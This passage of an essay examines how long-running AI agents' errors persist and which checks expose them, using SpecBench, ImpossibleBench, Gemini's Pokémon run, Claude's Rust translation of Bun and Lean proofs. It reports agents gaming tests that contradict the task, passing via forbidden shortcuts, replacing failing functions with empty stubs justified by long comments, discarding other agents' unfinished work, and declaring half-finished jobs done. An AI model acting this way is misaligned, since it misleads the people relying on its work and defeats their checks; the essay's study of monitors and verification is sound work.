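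The gap grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs also had large gaps. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings the gap widened. More revision against a fixed set of tests therefore cannot replace tests that cover more of the task.

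The gap is a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking, which is too strong because, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain an honest mistake.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates deliberate exploitation better because its tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass them only by ignoring the task. Frontier models often did this, and stronger models generally did it more, but in *SpecBench* stronger models had smaller gaps. The two results are compatible if stronger models complete possible tasks properly more often, but are also better at finding a way past the tests when they cannot.

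Developers can check how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. When the Qwen Team trained a coding model, it added a filter for badly designed tasks and a monitor of the agent's actions. On three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed through forbidden shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team still concludes that no fixed check stays effective as the agent improves, because a more capable agent can find weaknesses that an earlier one could not.

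Another safeguard is to hide some tests from the agent. The agent can run the visible tests without limit, while a developer uses the hidden ones to estimate how many errors remain. If the developer reports each hidden failure to the agent, the agent can fix more errors, but it also starts to fit its work to those tests, so the next estimate needs new hidden tests.

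## Long-running agents in practice

In several developers' published accounts of agents that worked on one task for days, errors tended to last longest where nothing outside the model could expose them. Agents often corrected mistakes within hours or days when a compiler, a test or a proof checker could detect them. The runs used different models on very different tasks, so the pattern alone does not prove that the checks led to faster correction.

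### A search for an item that did not exist

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue through a program that described the state of the game and turned the model's choices into button presses. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the player's way. In two later remakes the player must bring the guard tea, but the original game has no such item. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the agent looked for the tea anyway. The idea probably came from descriptions of the remakes in the model's training data.

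The way the agent stored its history helped such ideas persist. According to Google's description, reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the agent replaced its record of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. It also kept a list of three main goals and several lesser ones. A false claim could therefore be in the goals and several summaries at once, and correcting one copy left the others in the context. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "context poisoning" and warns that it can often take a very long time to undo.

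Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini reviewed the agent's context, criticised its play and tried to point out false beliefs. *Gemini 2.5* nevertheless names this reviewer as one cause of the agent's fixations. The reviewer had the same training as the player and read the same context, so it had no better information about the tea. The game provided little evidence either, because a guard's refusal to move looks the same whether the player lacks tea or something else.

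Poisoned context also led the agent into strange strategies. Instead of trying to walk out of an area, it sometimes made all its Pokémon faint, which sent it back to the nearest Pokémon Center and cost it half its money. A separate copy of the model with a short context and a specialised prompt did much better at finding routes, and solved one maze of moving floor tiles on its first attempt.

### Eleven days of translating code

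Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Until 2026 its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory mistakes. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

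The agents had three main sources of feedback. The first was the Rust compiler. The second was Bun's existing test suite, which ran unchanged on the new program because the tests were written in a third language, TypeScript. On one Linux system, the suite made almost 1.4 million checks. The third was review by other copies of Claude. Two copies examined every change in a separate context containing only the changed code, with instructions to assume the code was wrong.

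Sumner first tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. The agents then translated the rest before compiling any of it, and at one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A program saved the reports, grouped them and divided them among the agents. Once the code compiled, the agents worked on the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the Linux version passed all the tests a day and a half later.

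The agents made thousands of errors but did not have to remember them, because the compiler produced each list from the current code. Once an agent fixed an error, it disappeared from the next list. In reflective memory, by contrast, a note that a tool is broken can remain after the tool starts working.

The large number of separate tests also mattered. Chen and colleagues observe in their survey of long tasks that a single verdict on the outcome becomes less informative as a task gets longer. If the agents had learned only whether all of Bun worked, they would have received the same answer, "no", for most of the 11 days.

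Reviewers caught some mistakes in code that had compiled successfully. In one case, the new code handed memory to a library that would need it a moment later, then released it immediately. The library would have used the memory after its release and then released it a second time. A reviewer found the fault by working out the order of events. Sumner gives three such examples out of many, but doesn't say how many faults the reviewers missed or reported wrongly.

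### Code that compiled because it did nothing

When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with stubs, which have the right name and inputs but no real content. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. The stubs compiled because an empty function is valid code.

Sumner noticed this while reading the agents' output. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. The test suite would probably have caught many of the stubs later, but by then other code might have depended on them.

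Another fault appeared about two minutes into the main translation. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four copies. Testing the finished program would not have revealed this problem, because the commands removed work before anyone could test it.

### What a million checks missed

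Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after the complete test suite had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The translation still introduced at least 19 new faults, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One example involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. In Bun's Zig code, the code inside an assertion always ran. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the released program. One of these assertions also added a file to a list, so the program worked in the developers' test version but not in the released one.

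Two reviewers had read every line and still missed this, perhaps because they shared the author's misunderstanding of the difference between the two languages.

An agent introduced another fault by deliberately setting a storage limit to a temporary value of 64. It added a comment that a later phase would supply the right value, but none did. The temporary value reduced the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some users' projects exceeded that. The tests evidently included no project that large.

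All 19 known faults had been fixed by 8 July, within eight weeks of the merge, but there may be others. The new version of Bun also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, which the developers had tested with the same suite. This gives some idea of how much the tests could overlook.

After the merge, the team added a different kind of check, a program that feeds Bun unusual inputs around the clock and sends any failure to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review. By July the program had run Bun's parsers, which read files and code, 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. The team also went through 11 rounds of automated security review.

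A compiler project used an even broader test. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the C language over nearly 2,000 sessions, without active human intervention. The compiler can build Linux 6.9, the core of an operating system, for three types of processor, which is demanding because Linux is a very large program that other people wrote for other purposes. But a compiler could build Linux and still mishandle C programs that use features Linux avoids.

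### Fermat's Last Theorem

A proof checker can examine every step of an agent's work, which no test suite does. Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and, according to Anthropic, rests on 29,500 intermediate theorems.

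Several earlier attempts had failed, even though those agents also wrote in Lean. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Lean can reject a false proof, but it doesn't show whether another agent has already proved the same theorem or whether the theorem is needed. About 7% of the substantive code in the final proof came from these failed attempts.

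The agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform whose developers at Columbia University include Tianyi Peng, who directed the run. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind it, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and other agents could ask the platform which unproved statements were ready to work on. The agents no longer had to rely on their own notes to know what was finished. A false note that a theorem was proved would have been easy to expose, because the platform linked each theorem to its proof.

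Peng also gave occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. These set the agents' priorities, which Lean cannot do. The run therefore had a very strong check on whether each step was correct, but weaker outside help in choosing which steps to take.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) reports a second run, without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. A team of 1,000 agents completed the proof in 28.7 hours, using a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and its proof was a seventh as long.

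The two runs don't show how much the platform contributed, because the second team started with much more. The researchers gave it 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) that the first run had already proved. The second team also used a newer model. An automatic grader checked each submission, and the lead agent received 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

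### What a proof checker cannot see

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If an agent stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a correct proof of that much easier theorem. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, treats stating the intended theorem as a separate problem from proving it correctly.

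Lean users list further risks in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025). An AI-written definition may contain a mistake, familiar notation may have a new meaning, or the AI may have exploited a bug in Lean. One user recommended SafeVerify, a tool that takes the theorem's statement in one file and the AI's full work in another. The person who asked for the proof can write the first file, so the AI cannot change the goal.

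Anthropic dealt with the main risk in a similar way, using a comparison program to confirm that the theorem in the August proof matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof also has no unproved placeholders and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Placeholders are worth checking for because they are like stubs in a program.

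The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short and uses only whole numbers, so a person can easily check it. Other theorems, such as the classification of finite simple groups, need far more definitions. These groups are the basic building blocks of symmetry, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists all of them: two straightforward families, sixteen more complicated ones and 26 exceptions. An error in the definition of one of these groups would change the theorem, and Lean would not detect the error.

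### Errors in the published proof

The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that translated the proof into Lean in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code.

The agents had to work from publications that contained mistakes. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 noteworthy departures from the published record needed a resolution. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report a flaw in a published argument for the theorem and a different route that avoids it. According to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news article, the flaw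 had stood for nearly 40 years.

The Pokémon agent also started with a false claim that probably came from human writing. It could keep searching for tea because no response from the game ruled the item out. By contrast, a Lean proof with a gap is incomplete however many experts have accepted the argument, so the gap stays visible until someone fills it or finds a way around it.

Human experts can also find such flaws quickly if they look closely. In 1993, a reviewer found a critical gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem two months into an intensive check. Wiles then needed about a year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor. A check can reveal an error sooner without making it easier to correct.

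### How long the errors lasted

| Run | Error | What could expose it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Blue | Belief in a missing item | Hardly anything: the reviewer shared the player's context | Such beliefs often took a very long time to undo |
| Bun | 972 failing test files | Tests | Two days for all but 23 |
| Bun | Empty functions | A person reading the output | A few hours after new instructions |
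| Bun | 19 faults that passed the tests | Use of the program and later checks | Up to eight weeks after the merge |
| Fermat, early attempts | Confusion about the project's state | No reliable shared record | Until the move to a new platform |

The striking contrast between Pokémon and Bun is hard to interpret because Claude Fable 5 is a much stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025. Comparisons within one run are better evidence. In the Bun project, the same model corrected hundreds of faults that the tests could detect but left at least 19 that they could not. In the Fermat project, agents with access to the same proof checker failed without a reliable record of the project and succeeded with one, although the platform also made compiling faster and earlier theorems easier to find.

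These comparisons suggest that the check has to cover the whole goal, since agents may pass a narrower check with empty functions. They also suggest that the record of unfinished work should come from the current state of the code or proof where possible, because an agent's own account of its progress can be wrong. Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done among agents' typical failures on long tasks, and they find that the program around the model often limits how long a task the model can complete.

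### Recovery and the length of tasks

Researchers often describe an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. They measure length by how long the task takes a person. In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, identified better adaptation to mistakes as one source of longer horizons.

The earlier formula for error-free runs shows why recovery could matter so much. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without one. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes before they affect anything else, only 0.5% of its steps leave a lasting error, and it has an even chance of completing about 138 steps without one. Repairing 90% of its mistakes raises that number to about 693, as would making a tenth as many mistakes. Real recoveries take time and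 may be incomplete, so the true benefit is smaller.

A time horizon cannot show which of these improvements occurred, because it depends only on whether the agent finished. An agent that rarely makes mistakes can have the same horizon as one that makes many but recovers well. To tell these agents apart, researchers would have to plant errors in unfinished runs and see which models repair them, similar to what Pakhomov and colleagues did with their frozen tasks.

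The trend is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues accept that the measured horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but do not treat this as a law. Researchers disagree about whether the same task is comparable across generations of models, and whether benchmark results carry over to real work.

### What case reports leave open

None of these projects had a proper comparison run. Nobody translated Bun a second time without the reviewers, so we can't tell how many more faults would have reached users, or whether the tests would have caught them anyway. Translating a few dozen files again, with and without reviewers, would cost far less than the original project, whose model use cost about $165,000 at list prices.

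Published cases are also likely to be unusually successful. Anthropic sells Claude models, developed the ones that translated Bun and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and employs the people who wrote both accounts. Axiom also has a commercial interest in its result. The companies do mention some failures. For example, Martin and colleagues report that more than half of their runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to be stopped or restarted because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. But a company that abandons a project after a week has little reason to write about it, so the number of such failures is unknown. Academic surveys do not fill this gap, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs under-represents industrial work that appears only in blog posts or not at all.

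The successful projects also had unusually clear goals. Bun's old code defined what the new code should do, and mathematicians had already published proofs of both theorems. Someone who asks an agent to run a business or investigate a new question cannot supply a finished example or a complete set of tests. The agent may spend days on work that passes every available check but does not meet the person's needs.
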